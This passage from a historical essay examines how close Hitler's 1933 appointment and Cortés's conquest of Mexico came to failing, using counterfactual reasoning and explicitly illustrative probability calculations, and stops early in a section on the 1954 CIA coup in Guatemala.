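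The coalition partners were still arguing on the morning of the appointment. Hitler wanted new elections, but Alfred Hugenberg, whose conservative Nationalists the coalition needed, objected. According to The Weimar Republic's *January 1933*, an online timeline, rumours that Schleicher was about to stage a putsch sped up the talks, and Hitler overcame Hugenberg's doubts by promising to keep the same cabinet whatever the election result. Hindenburg then swore in a government with three Nazis, including Hitler.

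### Turner's argument

In *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), the Yale historian Henry Ashby Turner argues that Hitler's rise came very close to failing. He opens with the newspapers of New Year's Day 1933. The Frankfurter Zeitung announced that the Nazi assault on the democratic state had been beaten back. The Social Democrats' paper headed its editorial "Rise and Fall of Hitler". A writer in the Berliner Tageblatt imagined telling his grandchildren about Hitler but not quite recalling his first name, perhaps Adalbert. Turner thinks this optimism was reasonable at the time.

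In *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped*, a Washington Examiner review of Turner's book, David Frum explains that Turner thinks Weimar democracy was probably doomed by the early 1930s but denies that Hitler had to replace it. Schleicher was minister of defence as well as chancellor. Big business distrusted the Nazis, and the trade unions feared Hitler and liked Schleicher's plans for public works. Turner concludes that an able and ambitious general could have set up military rule, and that Schleicher could have done so even after Hindenburg stopped supporting him.

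Turner expects that the resulting regime would have been authoritarian and nationalistic, but neither totalitarian nor racist, and he calls it "distasteful, but not demonic". Many of its opponents might have gone to prison, but it would not have attempted genocide. It might have fought Poland for the territory Germany lost in 1919 while taking care not to provoke France or Britain, according to HistoryNet's summary of the argument. Turner expects that it would not have long outlived its leading figure. The generals would have quarrelled, and the republicans would have regained control.

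Some parts of this forecast need much more evidence than others. A sequence of limited war, French and British restraint and republican recovery becomes less probable with each added step. Turner's claim that Hitler nearly failed depends only on the first part of the forecast, that somebody else would have governed Germany. HistoryNet goes further and predicts that the Nazi party would have split and that Hitler would have shot himself, as he had told Joseph Goebbels he would if it fell apart. A reader may doubt that ending and still accept that Hitler would have remained out of office.

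The first part also has some statistical support. According to an alternate-history forum's summary of his last chapter, Turner notes that elected governments that failed in Europe between the wars were usually replaced by military or semi-military regimes rather than fascist movements. This is a useful base rate, although few of those countries had a fascist party that one voter in three supported.

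### If Hindenburg had granted the dissolution

Schleicher asked for two different things, so the counterfactual must specify which one he received. An ordinary dissolution on 28 January would have meant an election by 29 March. The Nazis might have lost more seats, but Schleicher had no large party behind him and would probably have faced the same crisis in April. The plan of 16 January would have given him longer. He wanted several months for the economy to recover and the extremist parties to shrink, and Kolb and Pyta find no sign that he shared Papen's wish to replace the constitution. The 16 January plan is the one to test because it had a better chance of keeping Hitler out for good.

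The counterfactual appears to require only a small change. Hindenburg had been prepared to go beyond the constitution for a chancellor he trusted. In August 1932 he told Papen that he would support him with the necessary powers in a conflict with the Reichstag, and on 1 December he was ready to do so again. JTA's *Reichstag Dissolved* (1933) records that within days of Hitler's oath, Hindenburg signed a dissolution for Hitler and Papen, although with a prompt election on 5 March.

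However, his refusal in January was a considered decision rather than an accident, so reversing it is not a minimal rewrite by Levy's test. Hindenburg's state secretary, Otto Meissner, swore in an affidavit (Meissner, 1945) that the president gravely doubted that Schleicher's proposal was constitutional and later refused to give him a blank cheque. Hindenburg could also quote Schleicher's own earlier warnings. In November nearly sixty officers and officials had met in Berlin to rehearse a state of emergency, and on 2 December an aide of Schleicher's told the cabinet that the army could hardly cope with the unrest that another Papen government would cause. That warning ended Papen's chancellorship, and eight weeks later it counted against Schleicher's own proposal.

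Kolb and Pyta mention Hindenburg's growing mistrust of Schleicher, but they give most weight to the alternative Papen was offering Hindenburg by late January, a cabinet in which conservatives would supposedly tame Hitler. A historian who imagines Hindenburg saying yes to Schleicher therefore needs an enabling counterfactual that removes or spoils Papen's offer.

Three connecting principles link the dissolution to Hitler's failure: the army would have obeyed, no uprising would have toppled Schleicher, and the Nazis would have gone on losing support. The evidence for the first two is good. By 27 January the army had finished a 37-page set of instructions for commanders in a state of emergency. The Social Democrats and their unions feared that the Communists would take over any general strike, and the Communists could not shut down the factories by themselves because their followers were largely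 unemployed. Workers also had less reason to strike against Schleicher because he had cancelled the most hated parts of Papen's wage decrees. Police gunfire had ended Hitler's putsch of 1923, and Kolb and Pyta think he would have been unlikely to risk another fight with the armed forces.

The third principle is shakier. The Nazis had lost votes in November and again in state elections in Thuringia, and stormtrooper units were breaking away. But in the small state of Lippe in mid-January, they won back half of the votes they had lost in November, and Schröder had raised their borrowing limit. One small election after an intense campaign is weak evidence of a recovery, but it casts doubt on a steady decline.

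A second-order counterfactual also matters here, because later events could still have brought Hitler to power. Hindenburg died in August 1934. If he had died at the same time in this alternative history, Germany would have needed a new president, and Hitler had already forced Hindenburg into a runoff in 1932. Schleicher would have had to beat Hitler in an election, find someone else who could, or cancel the vote. Dissolving the Reichstag would almost certainly have prevented Hitler's appointment on 30 January, but he would have had other chances.

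Turner's bolder suggestion, that Schleicher should have acted without Hindenburg, does worse under the minimal-rewrite rule. The real Schleicher resigned when Hindenburg refused him. A man willing to defy Hindenburg, a revered field marshal, would probably have behaved differently in the preceding months too, and might never have gained his confidence. Turner can reasonably blame Schleicher for his choice, but that does not show that a small change would have made him choose differently.

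### If Papen had not negotiated

Papen's role depended heavily on personal feelings. Kolb and Pyta allow that he may have hoped to revive his plans for an authoritarian constitution, but they are certain that he acted out of defiance and wounded vanity. President Hindenburg still trusted him completely after his dismissal, and they argue that this trust put Papen in a position to overcome Hindenburg's dislike of a Hitler chancellorship.

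Meissner likewise testified that Hindenburg hesitated until the end of January and wanted to make Papen chancellor again. In his account, Papen persuaded Hindenburg to appoint Hitler by arguing that the conservative ministers would restrict him, and by warning of a Nazi revolt and civil war if they let the opportunity pass. Meissner had reasons to emphasize Papen's role, since he had been one of Hindenburg's closest advisers and was giving evidence to Allied investigators. But Kolb and Pyta reach the same conclusion from a much wider set of records.

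Cancelling one meeting is a very small change, and it probably would not have stopped Papen from negotiating with Hitler. If Schröder had been ill on 4 January, the meeting in Cologne would have fallen through, but Papen would have kept his grudge and his access to Hindenburg. Another host was also available, since Papen and Hitler met again on 10 January at the home of Joachim von Ribbentrop, a Nazi businessman. An illness that kept Papen away from Berlin all month would have been a greater obstacle to the negotiations, although nothing in the situation made one likely.

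A better counterfactual has Papen negotiate but insist on leading the government himself. He had wanted this on 4 January, and Hindenburg preferred it. On 30 January, shortly before Hitler took the oath, *A German Crisis* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Post, still reported that republicans were alarmed by the prospect of a Papen cabinet with dictatorial powers. The only change needed is for Papen's ambition to outweigh his wish to be rid of Schleicher in the last week. Hitler had refused every lesser post since August, so he would probably have refused again.

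Without a deal, Hindenburg would have had to choose between Papen with emergency powers, Schleicher with emergency powers, and an unworkable Reichstag. Papen had alarmed the army in December. Kolb and Pyta think the army overestimated the resistance he would have met, but the officers' belief could have mattered more than whether it was correct. Hindenburg might have turned back to Schleicher. The first antecedent would then follow from the second, so counting them as two independent chances for Hitler to fail is misleading.

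Others were also pressing Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. Meissner names General Werner von Blomberg and the president's friend Oldenburg-Januschau, an East Prussian landowner. The president's son Oskar opposed the Nazis until he talked privately with Hitler at Ribbentrop's house. In the taxi afterwards, he said there was no help for it and the Nazis had to be taken into the government. These men might eventually have succeeded without Papen, but it is hard to see how they could have done so by 30 January, because Papen also brought Hugenberg and the other conservatives into the cabinet.

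### If Hitler had died in 1930

Lebow lists Hitler's near-fatal car accident, which he dates to the summer of 1930, among the small changes that could have altered history. Listverse, a website of popular lists, dates it to 13 March and says that a lorry hit Hitler's Mercedes and braked just before crushing it. The story comes from Otto Wagener, a Nazi economic adviser whose memoirs Turner edited, according to The New York Review of Books. If the account is right, Hitler would have died if the driver had braked a moment later. This counterfactual doesn't require changing anyone's beliefs or plans, and it needs no enabling counterfactual.

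Hitler's death in the accident would certainly have prevented his appointment as chancellor, but the consequences for Germany are much harder to trace. The Nazis held 12 seats in the Reichstag in early 1930 and won 107 that September, and historians have to judge how much of that rise came from the Depression and how much from Hitler. Other Nazi leaders, the conservatives and the voters would also all have behaved differently during the almost three years between the accident and the appointment.

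Turner devoted an earlier book, *Geissel des Jahrhunderts* (1989), to this question. According to Uchronia's entry on the book, he concluded that there would have been no Third Reich and no Second World War, and that Germany under a military junta would have remained a great power. This conclusion assumes that Hitler was irreplaceable. Mommsen observed in *Adolf Hitler in der Sicht von Gefolgsleuten und Zeitgenossen* that most research placed Hitler at the centre of the regime's decisions and regarded him as the source of its escalating aims. That would support Turner's assumption, but it concerns how the dictatorship behaved more than how the party could have entered government.

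Hitler's death might even have helped the party enter government. In 1932 Strasser urged him to accept a share of power, but Hitler held out for all of it. A Nazi party under Strasser could have joined a coalition months earlier as a junior partner. It is unclear whether the party would then have built a dictatorship.

Hitler's 1930 road accident is also poor evidence that his bid for office nearly failed. Any politician who travels by road might be killed before taking power, even one otherwise certain to win. A fatal crash would have stopped Hitler, but we can't tell from his survival how strong his position was in January 1933.

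### Would he have come to office later?

A structural historian can accept that Papen's intrigue was accidental and still doubt that it mattered. On this view, if this deal had fallen through, another would have come along, like the streetcars in McGeorge Bundy's remark. In the books that the New York Review essay discusses, Peter Fritzsche and Benjamin Carter Hett describe the conditions that could have produced such a deal.

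Removing Papen would have left the broader political conditions in place. Fritzsche, in *Hitler's First Hundred Days*, writes that the political system had "checkmated itself". The conservatives around Hindenburg wanted to destroy the republic but lacked popular support, while the Nazis had that support but needed the conservatives to let them into government. Hett, in *The Death of Democracy*, blames a political right that wanted to exclude more than half of the population from representation and courted the Nazis for that purpose. In July 1932 the Nazis and Communists together won 51.7 percent of the vote, so a majority had chosen parties that rejected parliamentary democracy. Schleicher, too, had been trying to harness Hitler since the spring of 1932.

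These conditions made it likely that conservatives would seek a bargain with the Nazis, but not as likely that Hitler would head the government. Hindenburg had rejected him as chancellor in August and November, when the same depression and the same elites favoured him and, in August, his party was larger. In *Takeover*, Timothy Ryback reconstructs these months from newspapers and diaries and finds that Hitler's manoeuvres kept failing until the last days of January.

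Fritzsche's own account also weakens the structural argument. He thinks the conservatives acted when they did because they feared that Hitler would ruin his party and leave them without a mass following to use against the left. If they were right, Hitler was becoming less useful to them, and a deal would have become less attractive with every month of delay. The structural argument is therefore strong for the spring of 1933 but weaker for 1934. The best defense of it is that even in decline the Nazis had a third of the voters, and parties of that size seldom disappear within a year.

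### Chancellor on 30 January, or dictator by 1935

The quarrel over elections shows that how close Hitler came to failing depends on which outcome is being studied. If Hugenberg had refused to give in, Hindenburg might have sent everyone home, and Hitler would not have become chancellor on 30 January. This counterfactual requires only a tiny change, and the result would have followed within hours. But nothing would have stopped the same men from settling their differences on the 31st. The quarrel is therefore excellent for studying how the appointment could have failed that day, but it may be of very little use for judging whether the dictatorship could have been prevented.

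If Hitler had dropped his demand for elections in order to be sworn in, he would have become chancellor on time but found the next steps harder. Instead, he told Hindenburg that the Catholic parties would not support him, and got him to dissolve the Reichstag. Without those parties, Time reported, Hitler was 46 seats short of a majority. The leader of the Catholic Centre complained that Hitler had broken off their talks deliberately. During the campaign, the government made 50,000 men from the stormtroopers, the SS and the Stahlhelm veterans' league auxiliary police in Prussia. After the Reichstag fire of 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that allowed arrest without trial. On 23 March, the Reichstag voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws by itself. Hitler took over the presidency when Hindenburg died.

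Each of those steps could have gone differently. Ritthaler (1960) still counts Hugenberg as an effective counterweight to Hitler in the original cabinet, and Papen was so confident in its conservative majority that he expected to corner Hitler. If the ministers had blocked elections in February 1933, Hitler might have lost office by the summer, as his two predecessors had after a few months.

Some invented figures make the relation between the two outcomes clearer. Suppose that an observer on 1 January gave Hitler a 20 percent chance of becoming chancellor within the month and, if he did, a 60 percent chance of being dictator by 1935. Suppose also that if January passed without an appointment, he had a 25 percent chance of a later one, followed by a 50 percent chance of dictatorship. His total chance of being dictator by 1935 was then

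0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.22,

or 22 percent. If he had missed his opportunity in January, it would have fallen to 12.5 percent. Now let a structural historian raise the chance of a later appointment from 25 to 70 percent and leave the rest alone. The total becomes 40 percent, and missing January lowers it only to 35. The two observers agree about January and about every document in the archives. They differ over a single number, the chance of a later appointment, which the criteria cannot supply.

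### Which hinge points are credible

By these criteria, Papen's decision to give up the chancellorship is the most credible point at which the appointment could have failed. He was choosing between two things he is known to have wanted, and the other choice would have led to failure within days. Hindenburg's answer to Schleicher is the next most credible, although it depended partly on Papen. Schröder's invitation, Schleicher's lack of boldness and the lorry are weaker evidence of near-failure. The invitation was easy to replace, Schleicher would have had to be a different man to act boldly, and the lorry has no bearing on the politics of 1933.

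The probability that Hitler would fail remains uncertain, and contemporary opinion is only a partial guide to it. The confident editorials of New Year's Day show that informed republicans expected him to fail. But the editorial writers did not know that Papen was about to meet Hitler in Cologne, and they wanted to believe that the danger was over. Anyone who knew about the talks would have put Hitler's chances higher, and they must have been much higher still after Hindenburg refused Schleicher on 28 January. A success probability of one in five on 1 January and well over one half on 29 January would fit the evidence. One in three on 1 January would also fit, and no document in the record would show which figure was better.

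## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés took more than two years to conquer the Aztec capital, whereas Hitler's appointment came out of a few weeks of bargaining in one city. Cortés narrowly escaped death or defeat several times. Assigning a probability to each escape and multiplying them gives an estimate of how likely he was to succeed, but the estimate depends on which escapes a historian counts, how they affected one another, and how far the historian believes Cortés, who is a main witness to most of them.

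### The campaign and its witnesses

Three cities controlled the Aztec empire. The greatest, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake, with causeways to the shore. Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with orders from the governor, Diego Velázquez, to explore but not to settle or march inland. According to *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico*, by the anthropologist Ross Hassig (2016), Cortés landed on the Gulf coast in April with about 450 men, founded the town of Vera Cruz against his orders, and marched inland in August with about 300. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him in September and then became his most important allies.

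He entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November as the guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, and stayed until the following spring, when Velázquez sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés went to the coast and defeated Narváez. While Cortés was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred unarmed Aztecs at a festival, and the city rebelled. Cortés returned, was trapped, and fled on the night of 30 June 1520. He recovered in Tlaxcala, came back at the end of the year with a large Indigenous army, and attacked the capital from May 1521 until its last ruler, Cuauhtemoc, surrendered on 13 August.

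*Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* describes these events up to October 1520. Cortés was writing to his king after disobeying the governor and losing the capital, so he had reasons to exaggerate the odds against him and to hide his losses. Later Spanish accounts are not fully independent of his. Francisco López de Gómara, who published a history in 1552, got information from Cortés. Bernal Díaz del Castillo fought in the campaign but wrote about it many decades later, as an old man in Guatemala, according to Oregon State University's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico*. *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán* (Molina Villeta, 2024), a study of the accounts of Cortés and Moctezuma, reports that one historian suspects Díaz copied parts of his story from Gómara. When all three men describe an escape, they may therefore provide only one independent account of it.

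The historian Matthew Restall goes much further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). He told Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that "many of the facts I examined turned out to not really be facts". Cañizares-Esguerra, in a review also titled *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, says that Restall attacks the assumption, made in every existing history, that Cortés led the conquest. Grunberg, in a hostile review, *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés* (2022), says that Restall presents Cortés as a mediocre captain who controlled neither his men nor events and owed his victories to his officers, smallpox and Indigenous allies. Grunberg accepts that smallpox and the allies were important, but replies that Cortés always took the final decisions and built the alliances deliberately. The dispute affects any estimate of how close the conquest came to failing, because if Restall is right,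 Cortés's death might not have stopped it.

### The narrow escapes

The war with Tlaxcala was the first serious danger. The Tlaxcalans had far more men but could not break the Spanish formation, and the Spaniards were too few to attack effectively. Hassig calculates that Cortés had lost over 45 Spaniards and was nearly out of food, so the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed him by continuing to fight. Instead they offered an alliance. Cortés told the king that he had fought 100,000 warriors on one day and more than 149,000 on the next, with hardly any loss, until the Tlaxcalans begged to become vassals. But he admitted that his men were calling him a madman and talking of going back to the sea.

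How close Cortés came to destruction depends on why the Tlaxcalans stopped fighting him. They were losing a long war against the Aztecs, and Hassig thinks they had seen that Spanish weapons could open gaps in an enemy line for their own much larger army to exploit. The historian Camilla Townsend, in an article reposted by Hall of Maat, puts more weight on Cortés's raids on undefended villages. On either account the Tlaxcalans had strong reasons to make peace, so a counterfactual in which they fight on must change a considered judgement, which counts against it under Levy's test for minimal rewrites.

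Tlaxcala's rulers disagreed, however. Hassig (2001), in *Counterfactuals and revisionism in historical explanation*, describes how Maxixcatl, who ruled one of Tlaxcala's four provinces, backed the Spaniards against a rival, Xicotencatl the Elder, whose son led the army. A slightly different balance between the two men might have been enough to change Tlaxcala's decision. Hassig warns that counterfactuals about private deliberations are unconvincing for societies that left no record of them, and Tlaxcala has no equivalent of the minutes kept by Schleicher's cabinet in Berlin.

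In October 1519, Cortés claimed to have escaped a massacre at the city of Cholula that was probably never planned. In the Spanish accounts, his interpreter, Marina, discovered that the Cholulans were about to attack with the help of 50,000 hidden Aztec soldiers, and Cortés struck first. Hassig doubts that the army existed, because most Aztec soldiers were working in the fields at that season and the three days between Cortés's arrival and the alleged reports of the army were barely enough to get a message to Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards also reported concealed pits with sharpened stakes, a standard European defence against cavalry, although the Mexicans had no horses. Hassig thinks Cortés killed the city's leaders to protect his supply line and punish an enemy of his new allies. If Cortés invented the plot, an estimate that multiplies his chances of surviving each danger should leave Cholula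 out.

Historians also disagree about the most famous episode, the seizure of Moctezuma. *Cortés Decides to Imprison Moctezuma* (Fitch 2004) reproduces Cortés's account of deciding, six days after entering the city, to hold the ruler in his own quarters. This would have been a huge risk for a few hundred men in a city of 60,000 to 250,000 people. Yet in the same passage Cortés promises Moctezuma that he will keep his liberty and his command, and Molina Villeta remarks that this sounds more like a change of residence than an arrest.

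Francis Brooks, whose work Molina Villeta summarises, argued that if Cortés had really controlled the empire from November 1519, he would have told King Charles at once. Townsend agrees with Brooks that Moctezuma's arrest probably took place in April 1520, when Narváez had landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. She explains that Cortés would have backdated it because Charles could annex only territories that came to him voluntarily or through a just war, so Moctezuma had to submit before his people rebelled. Restall denies that Moctezuma ever surrendered and, according to Grunberg, denies the imprisonment as well, although many witnesses testified to it. Molina Villeta thinks that Moctezuma chose an alliance because he expected thousands more Spaniards to follow. On that view, the danger to Cortés was that Moctezuma would change his mind at some point in the next several months, whereas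 in Cortés's own version he could have died on the day of the arrest.

In Cortés's account, his attack on Narváez looks like a run of good luck. Cortés had about 250 men, while Narváez could send out 80 horsemen and 500 foot soldiers and still leave others in camp. Narváez marched out to meet him, found nobody, and concluded that the Indians who had raised the alarm were wrong. That night Cortés caught one of two sentries, but the other ran back and gave half an hour's warning. Nineteen gunners guarded the stairs to Narváez's quarters, but the only gun they had time to light did not go off.

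Hassig thinks the victory owed more to bribes and treachery, though Cortés credited his success to God and complained to the king about Narváez's bribes. If Cortés had already won over enough of Narváez's men, the gun mattered little and the attack was safer than it looks. The close call would then resemble that of the sergeant in the colonel's coup, who nearly cut the wrong cable but was never likely to.

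On 24 June 1520 Cortés was back in Tenochtitlan with about 1,300 Spaniards, most of whom had come with Narváez. Six days later, with almost no food left, he fled at midnight under cover of a thunderstorm. By Hassig's count, the Spaniards lost over 860 men and fewer than 500 escaped. Townsend puts the dead at between 400 and 600. Cortés told the king he had lost 150, but this figure deserves little weight because he had the most to gain from a low one.

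Hassig warns against changing the weather in a counterfactual, because everyone can see it and will adjust to it. If clouds had covered the French coast on D-Day, both armies would have behaved differently. The Aztecs would have seen the Spaniards sooner on a clear night, but Cortés might have waited for a dark one, as long as his food lasted. The colonel's storm is a better antecedent because the colonel did not know that it had cut the president's telephone line.

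During the retreat, an Aztec army surrounded the survivors in what became known as the battle of Otumba. Cortés wrote that nearly all his men were wounded and thought their last day had come, until an enemy leader was killed and the fighting ended. If so, the expedition might have failed had that one man lived. But the assumption that the Aztecs would then have fought on until they had destroyed the Spaniards depends heavily on Cortés's word. Townsend considers the Spaniards nearly invincible on open ground, which would make Otumba less dangerous than the flight through the city. These men, however, were exhausted and had no more than two dozen horses.

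The Spaniards then had to hope Tlaxcala would take them in. Cortés feared the Tlaxcalans would kill him to recover their freedom, but they renewed the alliance, and Maxixcatl was still alive to support it. When he later died of smallpox, a teenage son succeeded him and the younger Xicotencatl regained influence. Hassig thinks this shift might have been fatal to the Spaniards if it had come earlier. Maxixcatl's survival through the summer of 1520 may be a better hinge point than Otumba, because an earlier death from illness would not require anyone to change their plans.

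According to Hassig, the counterfactual that best fits the minimal-rewrite rule comes from the siege. On 30 June 1521 Cortés chased Aztecs who were feigning retreat along a causeway and across a gap his men had neglected to fill. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards back against the gap, and four Aztecs were dragging Cortés away when a soldier named Cristóbal de Olea killed all four and died freeing him. The Aztecs captured 68 other Spaniards and sacrificed them. Most of the Indigenous allies left, and by Hassig's account returned only when they saw that the Spaniards had held out. Histories that draw on Indigenous testimony also cover this battle, so historians depend less on Cortés's account of it than they do for Otumba.

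Without Olea, Cortés would almost certainly have died, but it is less certain that the siege would have failed. Hassig expects that the Spaniards would have split into factions and retreated to Cuba, and that the allies would have had no reason to return. But Alvarado and two other captains had each started the siege with about 200 Spaniards and more than 20,000 allies. According to Oxford University Press's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the attackers, and the defenders were also fighting hunger and smallpox. If Restall is right about Cortés's officers, one of them could have finished the siege. Hassig concedes that killing Cortés would have made little lasting difference if his men had survived and returned with reinforcements under another leader.

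### Multiplying the escapes

Suppose that Cortés had to survive five hinge points: the war with Tlaxcala, the attack on Narváez, the flight, Otumba, and the causeway battle of 1521. The seizure of Moctezuma is a poor candidate while historians disagree about when and whether it happened. Suppose also that he had an 80 percent chance of surviving each one, given that he had survived those before it. These figures are illustrative, as are all the others in this calculation. His chance of surviving all five was

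0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or 33 percent. He was likely to survive each crisis and still likely to fail overall.

This calculation treats every failure as final, but Cortés recovered from the flight. He lost the capital, his cannons and most of his Spaniards, then took the city thirteen months later. If he could have recovered from half of the failures, each crisis had a 10 percent chance of ending the campaign rather than 20, and his overall chance of success was 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The difference between 33 and 59 percent comes entirely from second-order counterfactuals, which here are his possible recoveries after a failure.

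A judge has to decide what counts as failure before making this adjustment. Cortés failed in June 1520 and later recovered if failure means losing the capital. If it means the destruction of his army, he did not fail, and recovery from such a failure would have been much less likely. Someone who sets the survival chance at 80 percent because Cortés might regroup in Tlaxcala, and then halves the remaining 20 percent chance of failure for the same reason, has counted the possibility of regrouping twice.

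The estimate also depends on how many hinge points the judge lists. Cortés put down two mutinies by his own men, and Tlaxcala might have refused to take him back. Adding these three makes eight hinge points, which at 80 percent each give a success probability of only 17 percent. Leaving them out and counting the flight and Otumba as one crisis makes four, which give 41 percent for the same campaign. This is a form of unpacking, and the judge can correct for it by raising the chance of success for each part when dividing a crisis. If Cortés had an 80 percent chance of getting from the palace to Tlaxcala, and the judge splits the journey into two equally dangerous parts, each part should get about 89 percent.

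Each crisis changed Cortés's chances in the next. Narváez was a mortal threat when he arrived, but his defeat gave Cortés about a thousand more Spaniards. Narváez also drew Cortés to the coast, which gave Alvarado the opportunity for the massacre that set off the uprising. Narváez's expedition brought the smallpox that, according to Hassig, killed about 40 percent of the people of central Mexico within a year, including the ruler who had succeeded Moctezuma. A historian who removes Narváez to make Cortés safer also removes the reinforcements and perhaps the epidemic.

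Tlaxcala's attitude affected several crises. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that its rulers were firmly committed to defeating the Aztecs, and that they would have both welcomed Cortés in 1520 and helped in the siege if they were, but done neither if they weren't. His chance of getting both was then 80 percent. Treating the welcome and the help as independent events, each with an 80 percent chance, would wrongly give 64 percent.

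### Skill, luck and the allies

A commander's ability can link the crises in the same way. Suppose that before the campaign nobody could tell whether Cortés was an able commander, with a 95 percent chance of surviving each of the five crises, or a weaker one, with a 65 percent chance. If the two were equally likely, his chance of surviving the first crisis was 80 percent, as before. But his chance of surviving all five was

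½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44,

or 44 percent instead of 33.

In a hypothetical group of 200 commanders, half of them able, about 77 of the able ones survive all five crises, but only about 12 of the others do. That leaves 89 survivors, or 44 percent of the group. Since 77 of those 89 are able, a commander who survives all five crises is 87 percent likely to be able.

A list of Cortés's escapes meant to show that he was lucky may therefore be evidence that he was good at escaping. The first escape is little evidence of skill, since many weak commanders would have managed it, but few of them would have managed five. A judge who knew only that Cortés had survived four crises should put his chance of surviving the fifth at 90 percent, up from 80 percent for the first.

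The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If only one commander in ten were able, a man who survived all five crises would have a 43 percent chance of being able, so he would still more likely be a weak commander who had been lucky. Some escapes are also not evidence of ability. Olea would presumably have tried to save a weak commander too, and if that escape depended on luck alone, the 87 percent chance falls to 82 percent.

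A good commander should also get into fewer desperate situations. Cortés, however, went back into Tenochtitlan after the uprising had started and followed a feigned retreat across an unfilled gap. Suppose that 20 percent of able commanders, but 60 percent of weak ones, would have faced five such crises in one campaign. The probability that a commander who survived all five was able then falls from 87 to 69 percent. On these figures, five narrow escapes are still evidence of skill, but weaker evidence than surviving five dangerous tasks that someone else had assigned him.

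Hassig points out that central Mexican armies fought mainly between December and early April, when the harvest was in and the roads were dry. Until the summer of 1520, Cortés acted only outside those months, when his opponents had the fewest men available. Hassig credits Cortés with recognising the pattern but calls the timing of the first landing fortunate. He thinks Indigenous leaders, who supplied nearly all the soldiers, probably commanded the later campaigns.

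The lasting advantage might therefore have belonged to someone other than Cortés. In the calculation, "able" covers anything that helped him at every crisis, such as horses and steel, or Tlaxcala's wish to destroy the Aztecs. His survival alone does not show whether he owed it to his own talent or to his allies' interests. A talented man would still have his talent in another country, but he would need to find new allies with similar motives.

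### Cortés or some other Spaniard

Cortés's death would have ended his own bid for Mexico, but other Spaniards were already on their way. Two expeditions had sailed from Cuba to the same coasts in 1517 and 1518. In the summer of 1519 four ships belonging to Francisco de Garay, the governor of Jamaica, appeared near Vera Cruz, and their captain claimed the country for himself. Velázquez could raise an army larger than Cortés's within a year. Hassig calls Spanish expansion into the region "probably inevitable" and thinks a conquest a few years earlier or later would have made little difference. Townsend agrees that the Spaniards were often in a desperate position, but argues that Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" was bound to win because of European technology.

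Townsend supports this partly with other European victories in the Americas, including Hernando de Soto's over the Alabama Indians. But de Soto died on the Mississippi in 1542, and his men left without holding any territory. Other expeditions did worse. Maya warriors drove off the 1517 expedition, and its leader died of his wounds. In 1520 Garay sent more men to the river Pánuco, north of Vera Cruz. Cortés reported that the inhabitants killed 17 or 18 of them and the rest swam to their ships. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and led roughly 300 men inland, of whom only four reached Mexico. In Yucatán the Maya twice forced out the Spaniards, who gained a lasting hold only in the 1540s, and the last independent Maya kingdom survived until 1697.

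These cases count against Kokotajlo's (2020) claim, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts. His claim that they conquered the two largest empires in the Americas is better supported. An empire may have been easier to conquer than scattered towns because it had a capital to capture and resentful subjects to recruit. If so, the failures in Florida and Yucatán are poor comparisons for Tenochtitlan, and the base rate for attacks on empires must be estimated from very few cases.

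Suppose, again for illustration, that if Cortés had failed, another Spanish expedition would have had a 70 percent chance of taking Tenochtitlan within thirty years. If his own chance was 33 percent, the chance that some Spaniard would succeed was

0.33 + 0.67 × 0.70 ≈ 0.80,

or 80 percent. Raising Cortés's chance to 44 percent brings the total to only 83. All the work on his narrow escapes hardly affects the second question, which depends mainly on what would have happened after his defeat.

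The 70 percent figure is the hardest of these to defend. Later Spaniards would have had more ships and men, and smallpox would probably have reached Mexico with or without Narváez. But the Aztecs would have known about horses, guns and Spanish intentions, and the Tlaxcalans might have concluded that the foreigners were not worth joining. In arguing for inevitability, Hassig assumes that little would have changed on the Spanish side, and he does not show how a victory over Cortés would have changed the Mexican side.

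Taking the capital also did not give the Spanish control of Mexico. About a thousand Spaniards were in the country at the surrender in August 1521, and Oxford University Press describes two Indigenous states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, as the powers best placed to take over the region. Spanish captains kept fighting in and around the former empire for another 26 years, still with far more Indigenous than Spanish soldiers. A calculation about Spanish rule would have to include those years, which the five hinge points do not cover.

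## The CIA-backed coup in Guatemala, 1954

The calculation about Cortés used invented survival chances because nobody in Mexico wrote down any odds. In June 1954, US President Dwight Eisenhower asked his intelligence chief for the odds on the coup in Guatemala, which was going badly, and Eisenhower later published the answer. Odds stated before the outcome are not biased by hindsight, provided that whoever reports them remembers them correctly.

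### The invasion

Jacobo Árbenz, Guatemala's president, had taken over unused farmland, much of it from the United Fruit Company, an American firm. Eisenhower's administration regarded his government as a Communist foothold, and in 1953 the CIA began planning to overthrow him, on a budget of about three million dollars. It chose Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel with a small force in Honduras, to lead the rebels. His men could not beat the Guatemalan army. The State Department's *Editorial Note* to the cables of 17 June explains that every plan depended on the army acting at the same time. The CIA hoped that a few aircraft and a clandestine radio station would make the rebels look strong enough for the officers to turn on Árbenz.

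Castillo Armas crossed the border on 18 June with fewer than 500 men in several groups. Police in El Salvador had already arrested one group on its way. At the town of Gualán, 30 soldiers under a lieutenant fought 122 rebels for 36 hours, and only 30 of the rebels escaped death or capture. At Puerto Barrios, policemen and hastily armed dock workers drove off about 170 more, so Castillo Armas lost almost half of his regular force.

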